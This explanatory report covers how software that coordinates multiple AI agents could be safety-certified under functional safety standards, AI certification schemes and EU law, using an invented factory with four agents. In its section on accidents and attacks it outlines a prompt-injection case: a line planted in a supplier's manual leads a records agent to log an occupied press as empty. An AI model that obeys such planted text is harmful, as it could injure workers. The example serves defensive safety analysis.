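# Safety certification of software that coordinates multiple AI agents

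## What an orchestration layer does and what certifying it means

An orchestration layer, or orchestrator, is software that lets several AI agents work on one job. An agent is a language model that has instructions and tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal. The orchestrator assigns tasks to the agents, routes their messages, manages the memory they share and carries out the actions they request. If any of these actions could injure someone, a buyer, an insurer or a regulator may want an independent body to examine the system and certify that it is safe enough for its intended use.

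Certifying an orchestration layer is difficult because safety standards were developed for software whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance and then check. Engineers can't specify in advance everything an agent will do, so they can only run it many times and observe what it does.

As an illustration, an invented factory uses a system of four agents. A diagnosis agent works out why a machine has stopped, a planning agent breaks the repair into steps, a records agent reads and writes the maintenance log, and an equipment agent requests commands to the machines. The system handles 200 jobs a day and receives 40 requests a day to restart a machine, or 14,600 a year. The hazard is a restart while a technician is inside the machine. If the tolerable rate is one such restart in 300 years, that is one in about 4.4 million requests.

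### One job from request to restart

An operator types that press 4 has jammed and should be running again by noon. The planning agent splits the request into smaller tasks: finding the cause, confirming the repair, confirming that the press is empty, and restarting it.

Splitting a job among agents can easily go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a product in which a lead agent directs several subagents. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

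Next, the orchestrator matches each task to an agent, using a language model in some systems and fixed code in others. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents, describes routing components that run agents in strict sequence or in parallel without using a model. The difference matters to an assessor, the independent person or body who judges whether the system meets its requirements, because engineers can specify and test a fixed router with ordinary methods.

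The agents reply in messages. The diagnosis agent reports a worn feed roller, and the records agent reports that a technician has replaced it and signed out. The orchestrator writes both reports to shared memory, which is stored information that more than one agent can read or write, within a job or across jobs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a design in which this memory holds the analysis of the query, the previous steps, the tool results and the sub-goals, and the orchestrator rebuilds the state of the task from it at every step. The agents then don't have to carry the whole history, but if an entry is wrong, later steps build on the error.

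The equipment agent can restart the press only by producing a tool call, which is a request that ordinary software carries out, such as a database write or a command to a machine. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the cycle behind such a request. The agent observes its surroundings, retrieves relevant memory and proposes an action. A checker validates the proposal, software executes it, and the result updates both the surroundings and the memory. The paper separates read-only queries from irreversible operations such as payments, and describes designs in which riskier operations trigger extra verification or wait for a human to confirm. A restart can cause an irreversible injury, even though the restart itself looks reversible because anyone can stop the press again.

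An action gate is a checker that allows or blocks a tool call by fixed rules. It is ordinary, specifiable software that runs outside the language models, and it will matter a great deal for certification.

As it runs, the orchestrator keeps an execution trace, the ordered record of messages, memory reads and writes, tool calls and results. The trace may look different the next time an identical jam occurs. Anthropic's engineers report that their agents vary between runs even with identical prompts, and that one failed step can put an agent on an entirely different path.

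### Coordinator, chain or peers

In the plant example, every message passes through a central coordinator, the orchestrator. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing inconsistent agents, lists this design among the most widely used in practice. The orchestrator splits the request, assigns the work, monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop.

In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order, while peers exchange messages directly. In the peer-to-peer version in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), the agents complete two rounds of exchange, and then a mechanical vote combines their answers without using a language model.

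Each link between agents is a path along which a false statement can travel. Four agents have three handovers in a chain, four two-way links with a coordinator, and six as peers. For ten agents the counts are 9, 10 and 45, so a large group of peers gives an assessor far more to examine. A coordinator offers a single place to put a check, but a fault in it reaches every agent. The owner may still have good reasons to choose either arrangement, since *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that no single mix of central and peer coordination did best across task domains.

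Some measurements support the preference for a coordinator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several multi-agent arrangements, though not a chain, across 260 configurations. It estimated the extra computing work that coordination failures cause at 4.4 for central coordination and 7.8 for peer-to-peer, relative to 1 for a single agent. These figures are not accident rates, and the multi-agent systems failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did. The models date from 2025, and the tasks were ones such as web research and programming, where failures don't injure anyone.

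### Three routes to one accident

Suppose a technician is inside press 4. The records agent could send a false message that the technician has signed out, leading the equipment agent to request a restart. Or the technician could sign out at 10:05 and climb back in at 10:20 for a forgotten wrench, and a job at 10:25 could read the outdated 10:05 entry in shared memory. Even if every message and entry is correct, a setup mistake could give the diagnosis agent authority to restart machines, and the agent could then run the press to reproduce the fault.

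*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists similar errors: an invented fact, a misrouted message and an incorrect tool call. Any of them can cause more errors in later rounds of interaction and obscure where the trouble began. An investigator who sees only the injury could not tell which route led to it. But every route ends with a restart command to the press, and something other than a language model could still block the command at that point.

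### Functional safety in outline

That last barrier belongs to functional safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of its standard IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk (IEC, 2022). Functional safety is the part that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a switch that cuts the power when somebody opens the fence around the press contributes to functional safety, while the fence itself contributes to safety in general.

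A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions. A safety function is meant to bring the system to a safe state, or keep it there, to protect against a particular hazard. In IEC's example, a valve on a pressure vessel should open in two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent a rupture. In the plant, a safety function might block every restart command unless the sensors and the sign-in panel both show that the press is empty. IEC 61508 grades safety functions on four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest.

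A handbook from VDE Verlag, a German technical publisher, describes a safety system as one that either performs its task despite internal faults or goes to a safe state that its designers chose beforehand. For the press, the safe state is standing still with the power off, which is easy to specify because stopping the press harms nobody. A reactor that needs constant cooling can't be made safe just by switching it off, so an orchestrator controlling one would be much harder to certify.

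Safety engineers classify failures by their cause. Random hardware failures come from wear and decay, as when a relay's contacts weld together. Nobody knows when a particular relay will fail, but experience with thousands of relays shows how often they do. Systematic failures come from design faults and recur whenever the same conditions do. For example, if the specification overlooks the possibility of two technicians entering a press on one badge, the system will always report the press as empty when the first one signs out, even though the other is still inside.

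The remedies for hardware wear and software mistakes also differ. A second relay protects against wear in the first, but a second copy of the same software contains the same mistake. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several supposedly independent parts at once.

The IEC treats systematic failure as the reason safety integrity levels exist. It cites a study by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them and changes after commissioning in another 20%. The study is small and predates AI agents, but a system that takes its instructions in prose looks weak in both areas.

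A language model does not wear out, so its errors count as systematic. They fit that category poorly, though, because the same conditions may produce an error on one run and not on the next. An engineer who repeats a failed case and sees it succeed has therefore not shown that the fault is gone.

### Accidents and attacks

Safety in this sense covers accidents, but an orchestrator also needs security against attacks, because an attacker can deliberately cause the same restart.

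The characteristic attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent will read. Xu lists it among the risks of agents that use tools, because text retrieved from an untrusted source can change which actions they request. In the plant, an attacker might add a line to a supplier's manual telling the reader to record press 4 as empty. The records agent retrieves the manual, the false entry enters shared memory, and events continue as in the accident.

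An estimate of how often something happens by chance is of little use against an attacker, who can pick the moment and try again until the attempt works. Safety and security can also conflict. Locking an account after three failed logins is a sensible security measure, but it can lock out the person trying to stop the press. An assessor who looked at safety and security separately could miss that.

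### What a certificate is and whom it binds

People often use the following words as if they meant the same thing.

| Term | What it means | In the plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Someone determines a characteristic of the system by a set procedure | Engineers send restart requests to the action gate and count the unsafe ones that pass |
| Audit | Someone gathers information and evaluates how far the system meets requirements fixed beforehand | A reviewer checks the log of permission changes against the approval rules |
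| Safety case | The developer presents a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The argument that no restart command can reach an occupied press |
| Assessment | An assessor judges whether the system meets the requirements | The assessor decides whether that argument holds |
| Certification | An independent body states in writing that the system meets the requirements | The body issues a certificate for the restart function |

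The table's entries for testing, audit and certification follow ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that defines these terms, cited here as adopted in Slovenia (SIST, 2020). The table gives "assessment" the wider sense that safety engineers use, whereas the standard uses it for an audit carried out for accreditation, the formal recognition of certifiers.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of the standards but issues no certificates. Its web page, *Conformity assessment*, directs applicants to external certification bodies. *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021), from the American accreditor IAS, goes through those bodies' duties clause by clause. A certifier must be a legal entity that others can hold responsible for its certification activities, and it must have insurance, reserves or something similar to cover its liabilities. It may not design,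 make, install or maintain the product it certifies, or sell consultancy to its clients.

The client's obligations under the agreement are at least as demanding. The plant's owner would have to keep meeting the requirements after certification, give the certifier access to records and equipment, keep a file of complaints, and claim nothing beyond the certified scope. The owner must also report without delay any change that may affect conformity, which for a system of agents could happen every week. Anthropic found that small changes to a lead agent can unpredictably alter the behaviour of its subagents, so the owner may have to report a reworded prompt or a new model version from the supplier.

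Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (October 2026) states that managed hosting changes where the code runs, "not who owns the outcome". A customer who rents the platform still has to produce evidence that the whole system behaves correctly.

A certificate conveys assurance that the product fulfils the specified requirements. It does not promise that no accident will happen, and the SIST text adds that such assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". The level of assurance depends on the scheme. The introduction to ISO/IEC 17065, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), mentions schemes that follow initial testing with surveillance of the supplier and of samples from production, and others that consist of type testing alone. Because these agents change so often, a single round of tests at the start would provide little assurance.

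An assessor therefore has to ask whether an orchestrator is safe enough for a particular use and under particular assumptions, because the same software might draft meeting notes in one building and restart presses in the next. In the plant, it handles 40 restart requests a day on machines that people climb into, and the limit is one unsafe restart in 300 years. The assumptions might include that technicians always sign in, that the sensors still work when dusty, that only the equipment agent can request a restart, and that nobody replaces the model without saying so. If the night shift has stopped signing in, the assessor's conclusion no longer applies to that shift.

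## What functional safety standards allow when language models are involved

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety functions in every industry, and committees have derived narrower standards from it, such as IEC 62061 for machinery. An assessor of the press would probably use a machinery standard, but the committees are deciding how to treat AI at the level of IEC 61508. So far they accept a language model working beside a safety function, under conditions, but offer no recognised way to certify one inside it.

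### From hazard analysis to decommissioning

IEC 61508 organises safety work as a life cycle. The owner first describes the press and its surroundings, lists the hazards and estimates their risks. Next the owner decides how much each risk must be reduced and by which measures. Engineers then specify, build and install the safety functions, and validate them on the real machine. The remaining phases are operation and maintenance, modification, and decommissioning. When someone proposes a change, engineers work out which earlier phases it affects and repeat them.

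The draft new edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions. A plant's analysis would therefore have to consider a line that an attacker inserted into a supplier's manual, although the draft refers engineers to separate security standards for the defences.

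### Failure rates for functions, rigour for software

Each SIL corresponds to a range for how likely dangerous failures are, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone. The standard uses two measures of this likelihood, depending on how often the function has to act.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) | The same as one failure in about | Chance of failing when needed (low demand) |
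|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ |

Low demand means at most one demand a year. A typical example is a relief valve that opens once in several years, for which the useful figure is the probability that it fails to open when needed. The plant's action gate would count as low demand only if no more than one of the 14,600 restart requests a year arrived while somebody was inside a machine. Nobody can guarantee that with language-model agents, so the hourly measure applies, and the limit of one unsafe restart in 300 years falls in the SIL 2 row.

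Engineers can estimate how often relays and sensors will fail from wear, but software failures are systematic. The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It allows developers to claim that a function meets its target if they have satisfied all the standard's requirements.

For software, those requirements mostly concern how people work. The consultation text for the software part from BSI, the British standards body, describes techniques for avoiding and controlling faults that become stricter as the required "systematic capability" rises. Systematic capability has four grades, SC 1 to SC 4, which match the four SILs. Engineers writing the gate for a SIL 2 function would trace each line of the design to a requirement, review it, test each module and repeat old tests after a change. The full list is long. In The 61508 Association's guide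 for assessors, *CASS GUIDE 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES v3.3* (2023), about 80 of the 98 pages cover what assessors should evaluate in software.

Gate code is rated SIL 2 because its engineers followed practices that industry experience associates with the low failure rate SIL 2 requires, not because anyone has counted its failures.

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and contains little about AI. Its tables list AI as a way of correcting faults and mark it as not recommended at SIL 2 and above.

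### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO and the IEC published fuller guidance in 2024 as the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report classifies AI by how well engineers can show that the technology is safe and by how closely it is tied to a safety function.

The first scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology entirely with existing safety standards. Those standards only partly cover class II technology, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that cover the rest. For class III, engineers can't identify enough extra requirements and methods, because no known methods would establish the necessary properties.

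The second scale, the usage level, has six steps. The plant cases here are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible case in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | A camera model decides whether the press is empty |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but can't make automatic decisions | A model looks for signs that a sensor is wearing out |
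| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts the gate's code |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | A language model drafts the code of a safety display |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Agents change how often the gate has to block a restart |
| D | Stays outside, and segregation and behaviour control prevent any effect | A model on a separate computer summarises the shift |

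Existing standards suffice for class I at every level. Class II needs the extra requirements at levels A1 to C. For class III at those levels, TR 5469 states that no adequate set of methods was known when it was published. At level D, existing standards suffice for all three classes because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the model may keep learning during operation.

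Level B1 may surprise developers, who now routinely let language models write code. Read strictly, the scheme provides no approved way to use a class III model, even to draft the gate's code. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4, which contains the definitions for the new edition, defines "direct verification" as checking a tool's output without depending on any other software tool. Having a second language model review the first one's code would not meet that definition.

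### Placing the parts of the plant

Fixed routing code isn't AI in any useful sense, so engineers can treat it like class I. If it has no part in the safety function, they mainly need to show that a fault in it can't interfere with the gate.

The permission checks in the action gate are also ordinary code, but they make up all or much of the safety function, so they need the full SIL 2 development process. The gate must also take its facts directly from the sensors and the sign-in panel. If it instead read the records agent's entry in shared memory, a language model would supply the decisive input, and the AI would move from outside the safety function to level A1.

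Suppose the owner replaces the fixed router with a small model trained on past requests. TR 5469 allows class I for models so simple that engineers can understand and verify their parameters, which might cover a linear formula with a dozen weights. A neural network would more plausibly be class II. The router chooses among only four agents, so engineers can define a correct choice and test for it.

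For class II, the technical report divides the making of an AI system into three stages: collecting data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, the developers name the properties they need, choose methods for achieving them, and set acceptance criteria. For the router, they might require the data to include rare jobs such as a fire in the press, the training to be repeatable, and the error rate to stay below a limit for every type of job. The criteria must then form part of an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

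A language-model planner is harder to classify. TR 5469 puts deep-learning models in class II or III more often than class I, because people can't follow what their parameters represent. If the plant's owner buys the model from a supplier, the owner can't examine the first two stages. The third stage produces plans in open-ended prose, so nobody can list the correct answers. Class III is therefore the prudent choice. A developer could argue for class II if the planner only picked steps from a fixed list, because it would then resemble the trained router.

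Because the planner is in class III, its usage level decides whether the plant has any route to approval, and the choice between levels C and D is close. The technical report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, which the agents do whenever they request a restart. A developer who wants level D would have to show that this influence can't matter. The gate would have to be designed on the assumption that somebody is inside the press at every request, ordinary software would have to cap the number of requests, and no other path could lead to the motor. Without that evidence, an assessor could reasonably insist on level C, where a class III planner has no route to approval.

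*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an easier case. Its models predict how leaking hydrogen will spread and show the result to operators, while an independent emergency shutdown runs on a conventional safety controller. The paper classifies the models as level D. The plant's developer would have more to prove, because the plant's agents request machine commands rather than just informing people.

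An older rule in IEC 61508 also lets engineers leave an ordinary control system outside the safety process, provided that it is separate from the safety system and that they have identified its foreseeable dangerous failures. They may then claim a dangerous failure rate no lower than one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The rule suits an orchestrator quite well because it assumes that the controller will sometimes fail. Even that claim needs supporting data, though, and it is hard to list all the foreseeable dangerous failures of a language model.

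### The third edition and the missing specification

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three technology classes. Its first part applies to class I software, and to class II software together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is still in preparation. For class III, it mentions only the hardware, allowing engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the computers that run the software. The processor running a language model could therefore have a SIL claim even though the model's output had none.

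This wording comes from the 2025 draft, and the final text may differ. In IEC's 2026 listing, Part 1 still relies on outside guidance to clarify its scope on AI, so the committee seems to have kept its approach. Voting on the final text of Part 1 and Part 3 (software) closed on 13 November 2026, and both were still in development in mid-November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, assessors work with the 2010 edition and can use TR 5469 only as guidance.

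TS 22440 is further behind. ISO (2026) registered its three parts, which contain requirements, guidance and worked examples, as committee drafts in February. At that stage, the committee's own experts review the text, which may still change considerably. The comment period for the worked examples ended on 11 April, and the hydrogen paper still described the specification as a committee draft in October.

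According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the requirements will cover AI within a safety function, AI used to develop a safety function, and conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI. The plant uses the third arrangement. BSI explains in its project notice that specialists from the international AI and functional safety committees are writing the text together.

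The new edition may therefore appear before the specification that its class II rules depend on. The standard would then allow an owner, in principle, to put the trained router inside the safety function, but an assessor would have no agreed requirements to check it against.

### Certifying a part before anyone knows its use

Most owners will buy an orchestrator instead of writing one, and the vendor can't know whether a customer runs presses or hospital pumps. IEC 61508 deals with this through the "compliant item", a component whose maker claims to have met particular clauses of the standard. Gofore (2025), a consultancy, notes that independent bodies such as the German TÜV organisations frequently assess these items, and that people sometimes call this assessment safety certification.

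A SIL belongs to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the switch that cuts the power, so a compliant item has no final SIL of its own. A software component can instead have a systematic capability (SC). A gate with SC 2 is suitable for a SIL 2 function, as long as the customer follows the vendor's instructions and the rest of the function is good enough. Buyers easily overlook this when a brochure describes a product as "SIL 2 certified".

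The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has a similar arrangement called the "safety element out of context". A supplier might develop a brake controller without knowing which car it will go into. It assumes certain safety requirements and driving conditions, writes them down and designs to them. The carmaker later checks each assumption against the actual vehicle. If one is false, somebody has to change the component or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

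The vendor of a compliant item states its assumptions in a safety manual. An orchestration vendor could credibly make a safety claim only for its product's ordinary code, above all the action gate, and the manual would have to state that the claim excludes everything the agents write. The manual would also specify exactly what the gate does. For example, the gate might block a tool call if an input is missing or any condition in the customer's rule file fails, and respond within a stated time.

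The manual would also have to state what the customer must provide. Every command to the machine has to pass through the gate, and the facts the gate checks have to come from sources that no agent can alter. The agents' software must not interfere with the gate's software. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 has an annex on keeping programs on one computer independent in space and time. In the plant, an agent must not be able to overwrite the gate's memory, and an agent stuck in a loop must not use up the processor time the gate needs. Another annex covers systems that customers configure with data. A wrong line in the rule file can be as dangerous as a wrong line of code, so the manual should explain how to check the file.

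The manual should also list versions, known defects and permitted changes. Customers will want to know whether they can replace the language model without a new assessment. The gate may not need one if the vendor has shown that it works the same whatever the agents request.

The assumption most likely to fail is that blocking a command is safe, as it is for the press. A blocked command to a hospital infusion pump could leave a patient without a drug. A customer who overlooked this assumption in the manual could create a new hazard by installing a correctly built gate.

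### Whether the standards suit language models at all

Supporters of the existing standards point out that most of the work they require has little to do with how a language model operates. Someone still has to list the hazards, control changes and keep the safety function separate. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, takes this position in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024). The IET offers its advice to supplement IEC 61508 and expects developers to justify any use of AI against the standards' principles, even if they need different techniques to do it.

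In *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing", Digi.no, 2026), Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the certification company DNV, argues that making the AI itself safer is important but insufficient. He thinks the surrounding system should detect the AI's errors and limit their consequences.

The first objection to using language models concerns specifications. According to the IET guidance, traditional safety arguments rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is always safe. Much of an AI system's behaviour comes from data, and the methods for building it differ greatly from those that safety standards recommend. The guidance concludes that developers will need alternative safety arguments, but says there are no generally agreed norms of good practice yet. TR 5469 lists several problems with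 checking AI, including the lack of a prior specification, limited test coverage and unpredictability.

A second objection is that careful development may not be good evidence of a low failure rate when the software uses a language model. The IEC draft bases its requirements on experience and judgement from industrial practice, and that experience comes from conventional software. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, so a team could follow every step of the process for a language-model planner and learn little about how often it will fail.

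Direct measurement could fill part of the gap. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures such as the rate of unsafe actions over whole runs, and suggests them as evidence for functional safety analysis. In the plant, that rate would help estimate how often the gate has to block a restart. It would be weak evidence for the safety function, since it depends on which jobs the testers chose and can change when the model is replaced.

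The objections rule out a language model inside the safety function, but they are much weaker against the plant's design, because its safety requirement is simply that the press must not start while anyone is inside. Engineers can specify and build a safeguard that enforces this without specifying the agents. The approach is harder to apply where the safe action depends on the situation. Agrell's article mentions an autonomous ship that misreads its surroundings and chooses a course that increases the risk of a collision. A checker for that ship would have to judge which course is safe, since stopping is not always the answer. It might need to interpret the same radar and camera images that the ship misread, and could then need AI of its own.

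## Certificates and rules that already cover AI agents

No established scheme certifies an orchestrator as a whole. The available certificates apply to an AI agent, to the organisation that runs it, or to a conventional product such as the action gate. A buyer who confuses them may pay for a certificate unrelated to the hazard. Most of these schemes are voluntary, but European Union law can require a manufacturer to use an outside assessor, and from January 2027 this requirement also applies to some safety components that use machine learning.

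### AIUC-1, a certificate for an agent

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a reseller's listing, gives 51 requirements, divided into 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so those counts may be out of date. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes seven mandatory requirements on data, including limiting what an agent collects and keeping each customer's data separate.

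An auditor reviews the applicant's controls once a year, while AIUC tests the agent before certification and at least quarterly afterwards. BSI says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that its audits for the scheme examine governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says that auditors must also examine production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make it misbehave. Both firms sell these audits, but repeated testing of the agent is an advantage over schemes that check only paperwork.

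The scheme's independence is weaker. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests, and no outside accreditation body oversees it. The applicant chooses its auditor and, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", also chooses which agent to submit and with which tools. A supplier could truthfully advertise a certificate for the plant's records agent when nobody had examined the equipment agent, so a buyer should first ask what the certificate covers.

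Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for audit and advisory firms, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in May. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, agreed to let certificate holders on its STAR registry display the AIUC-1 mark, so buyers can find some holders there.

AIUC-1's clearest rules for agents that work together concern the connections between them. MCP Shield, a security vendor, describes a 2026 update that extends caller authentication and encryption to MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. The update also applies authorisation, validation and logging to more tool calls. In the plant, these controls would help to show that a message came from the records agent and that nobody altered it on the way. They would not show that its content was true, so the equipment agent could still receive an authenticated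 message wrongly reporting that the technician had signed out.

The choice of scope could make this worse. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that an agent's wrong decision can cascade across connected systems. If the plant's owner submitted only the equipment agent, because it requests the machine commands, the audit could miss an error that begins with the records agent. However, in comments to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, AIUC listed multi-agent interactions among the risks that the Board's report had rightly covered.

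### ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate for an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation defines the system's scope, assesses risks, selects controls, audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. An external auditor then checks that these arrangements exist and are followed. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

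A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that perform these audits, including their auditors' competence in AI. Accreditation bodies supervise these certifiers. Fieldguide's announcement describes the audit firm Schellman as the first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation body. AIUC-1 has no comparable outside supervision.

Critics of ISO/IEC 42001 usually complain that a well-managed company can still sell a product that behaves badly. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) argues that such broad frameworks help but do not by themselves provide technical testing of agents. Drata has an interest in this argument because it sells software that supports AIUC-1, but an academic paper supports part of it. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025)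 found that ISO/IEC 42001 works mainly at the management level and does not prescribe the technical properties a system needs. The plant's owner could therefore hold the certificate even if no auditor had ever sent a restart request to the gate.

Defenders of management certificates can reply that test results apply only to the version tested. Whenever a prompt or a model changes, somebody has to notice and repeat the tests. A certified management system gives outsiders some reason to believe the owner has a working procedure for such changes.

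That is a good reason to want a management certificate as well as a product assessment, but it doesn't resolve the original complaint. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the law, and a buyer can't learn them from the certificate. The certificate therefore can't support a claim of one unsafe restart in 300 years.

### ISO/IEC 17065 and the missing product standard

ISO/IEC 17065 sets duties for certifiers but contains no technical requirements for any product. Those come from a separate standard or from the rules of a certification scheme. When a vendor advertises "certification under ISO/IEC 17065", the buyer still has to ask which standard or scheme the certifier checked the product against.

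A certifier can assess the action gate against IEC 61508 or a machinery standard derived from it, but there is no suitable standard yet for the language-model planner. A scheme owner could still write narrower requirements for the orchestrator's ordinary code, such as that it logs every tool call and never delivers one job's messages to another, since engineers can specify and test both properties. A certificate based on such requirements would be accurate and useful, provided that nobody presented it as covering the agents' decisions.

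Kang and colleagues looked for standards that fill this gap, reviewing governance standards and technical ones on data quality, the quality of AI systems and the robustness of neural networks. They concluded that none addresses several agents under central coordination, where checks have to operate while the system runs and guarantees have to hold from one component to the next. They make a similar criticism of the EU AI Act, which they say concentrates on individual systems. They had a motive to find a gap, since their paper proposes a framework to fill it, and AIUC-1's newer rules on connections between agents have since filled a small part of it. But their main finding still looks right. It also fits the plant, where each of the four agents could pass its own assessment and together they could still request a restart based on an outdated entry in shared memory.

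Kang and colleagues report that ISO is developing standards for multi-agent systems and agent protocols. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing security guidance through its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, or COSIS. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular kind of system. NIST proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. By early December 2026, the project page listed no multi-agent overlay, only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026.

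The project changed its name in October because an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but it still covers ordinary AI systems. The overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A finished multi-agent overlay would therefore help an assessor deal with a line that an attacker had inserted into a supplier's manual, but it would not set a tolerable rate of unsafe restarts.

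Two other documents from 2026 address groups of agents, again as guidance without a certificate. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, and "Multi-Agent Stability" is one of its ten principles. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, provides a framework for organisations whose agents work across company boundaries. The framework would become relevant to the plant if, for example, a supplier's agent began sending messages to the records agent.

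### When European law requires an outside assessor

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under it, the need for an outside assessor depends on two lists in Annex I:

- For a product in Part A, the manufacturer must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.
- For a product in Part B, the manufacturer may assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards, or official common specifications, that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has recognised as a way to meet the law.
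- For any other machine, the manufacturer assesses its own product.

According to the European Parliament's summary, one of Part A's six categories covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Another covers machines with such a system built in. For these machines, the duty applies only to that system, not to the rest of the machine, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

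The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The narrow reading covers only models that keep learning after delivery. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the phrase also covers models frozen after training, because training makes behaviour hard to predict either way. Intertek would gain customers if regulators agreed. Parts of the regulation point towards the narrow reading, since they mention a "learning phase" and require manufacturers to consider how a machine is intended to evolve over its lifetime. But Intertek is right that unpredictability is a problem in frozen models too.

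The Commission's forthcoming guide may help, although it will not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the drafting group had not fully approved the Commission guide's text on AI safety functions by November 2026.

For now the dispute matters less than it seems to, because a vendor would probably need an outside assessor on either reading. Suppose the vendor sells a camera with a frozen model that detects people inside presses. On Intertek's reading, the camera belongs in Part A and needs a notified body. On the narrow reading, it still belongs in Part B, which includes devices that detect the presence of persons, and the vendor could avoid a notified body only by following standards that cover all the requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes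 that the regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet.

All machines must also meet the regulation's safety requirements, whoever assesses them. A machine must not start unexpectedly, and an error in its control logic must not create a hazardous situation. Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks where the risks call for it. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, so it would be hard to justify giving an equipment agent permission to edit the gate's rule file. Manufacturers must also enable a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

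### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

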